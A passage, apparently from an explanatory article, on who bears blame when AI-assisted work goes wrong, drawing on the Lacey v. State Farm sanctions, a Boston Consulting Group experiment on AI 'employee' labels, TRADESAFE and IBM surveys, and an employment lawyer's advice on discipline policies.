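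Courts also have trouble assigning blame when several people contribute to the work. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a lawyer at one firm used AI to make an outline, lawyers at a second firm turned it into a brief, and apparently nobody checked the citations. Vaquill reports that the retired judge handling the case called it "a collective debacle". He ordered the two firms to pay a combined $31,100 and did not penalize the individual lawyers further. This treats the problem as an organizational error, which fits the facts better than blaming whoever worked on the brief last.

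### Who gets blamed, the employee or the AI?

Even without a promise of forgiveness, people can become careless if they feel that the AI is responsible. In an experiment by Boston Consulting Group, more than 1,200 human resources and finance professionals reviewed the same document containing several errors. Each read that it came from either a human employee, an AI tool or a named AI "employee". Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, reports that people in the AI "employee" group found fewer errors, felt less accountable and were more likely to ask a colleague to review the work.

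The document was the same, so the label alone seems to have made people less careful. At a firm that calls its model "Alex, research associate", the consultant may therefore check its work less carefully and leave more for the colleague who reads her draft to fix. The experiment involved a single document, so people might behave differently after they have used an AI "employee" for months and know its weaknesses.

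When an AI error hurts somebody, observers tend to blame people higher up. TRADESAFE, which sells safety equipment, asked 514 American workers in fields such as manufacturing and construction about a scenario in which a faulty safety procedure led to a serious injury (Tilo, 2026, *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?*). If an AI had drafted the procedure and nobody had reviewed it, 56% blamed company leaders or the safety department. That share was 49% when a person had written the procedure, and 39% when somebody had reviewed the AI's draft. Only 9% blamed the employee who handled the unreviewed AI draft.

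Employees see their own position differently. In an IBM survey of 8,800 employees, 43% said that they take the blame when AI goes wrong, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *‘It was the AI, not me’* (2026). The two results are compatible, because people can blame management for a stranger's injury and still expect their own manager to blame them. Both surveys measure opinions and don't show whom firms discipline.

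Many firms haven't decided in advance who is accountable for errors when AI is used. Only 18% of the workers in TRADESAFE's survey knew of a formal policy on this for AI-assisted safety content. In the same survey, 74% of leaders said someone independently reviews AI-written safety documents, compared with 36% of frontline workers and 23% of safety professionals. If the safety professionals are right, many leaders are relying on reviews that don't happen.

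Vanessa Lapointe, a Canadian employment lawyer, told Canadian HR Reporter that employers should have a clear policy and train their staff before they discipline anyone for an AI error. The policy should cover which tools staff may use, what information they may enter, what a person has to review, and what happens when something goes wrong. She considers discipline appropriate for an employee who knew the rules and pasted unchecked output into client work, but she distinguishes this from a mistake that a proper check failed to catch.

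Lapointe's distinction is close to that of just culture, and by it the consultant with the deadline would be at fault. But she also advises against fixed punishments for particular mistakes and wants employers to investigate first. In this case, they should ask whether the consultant had any way to find the other two hours and 20 minutes.
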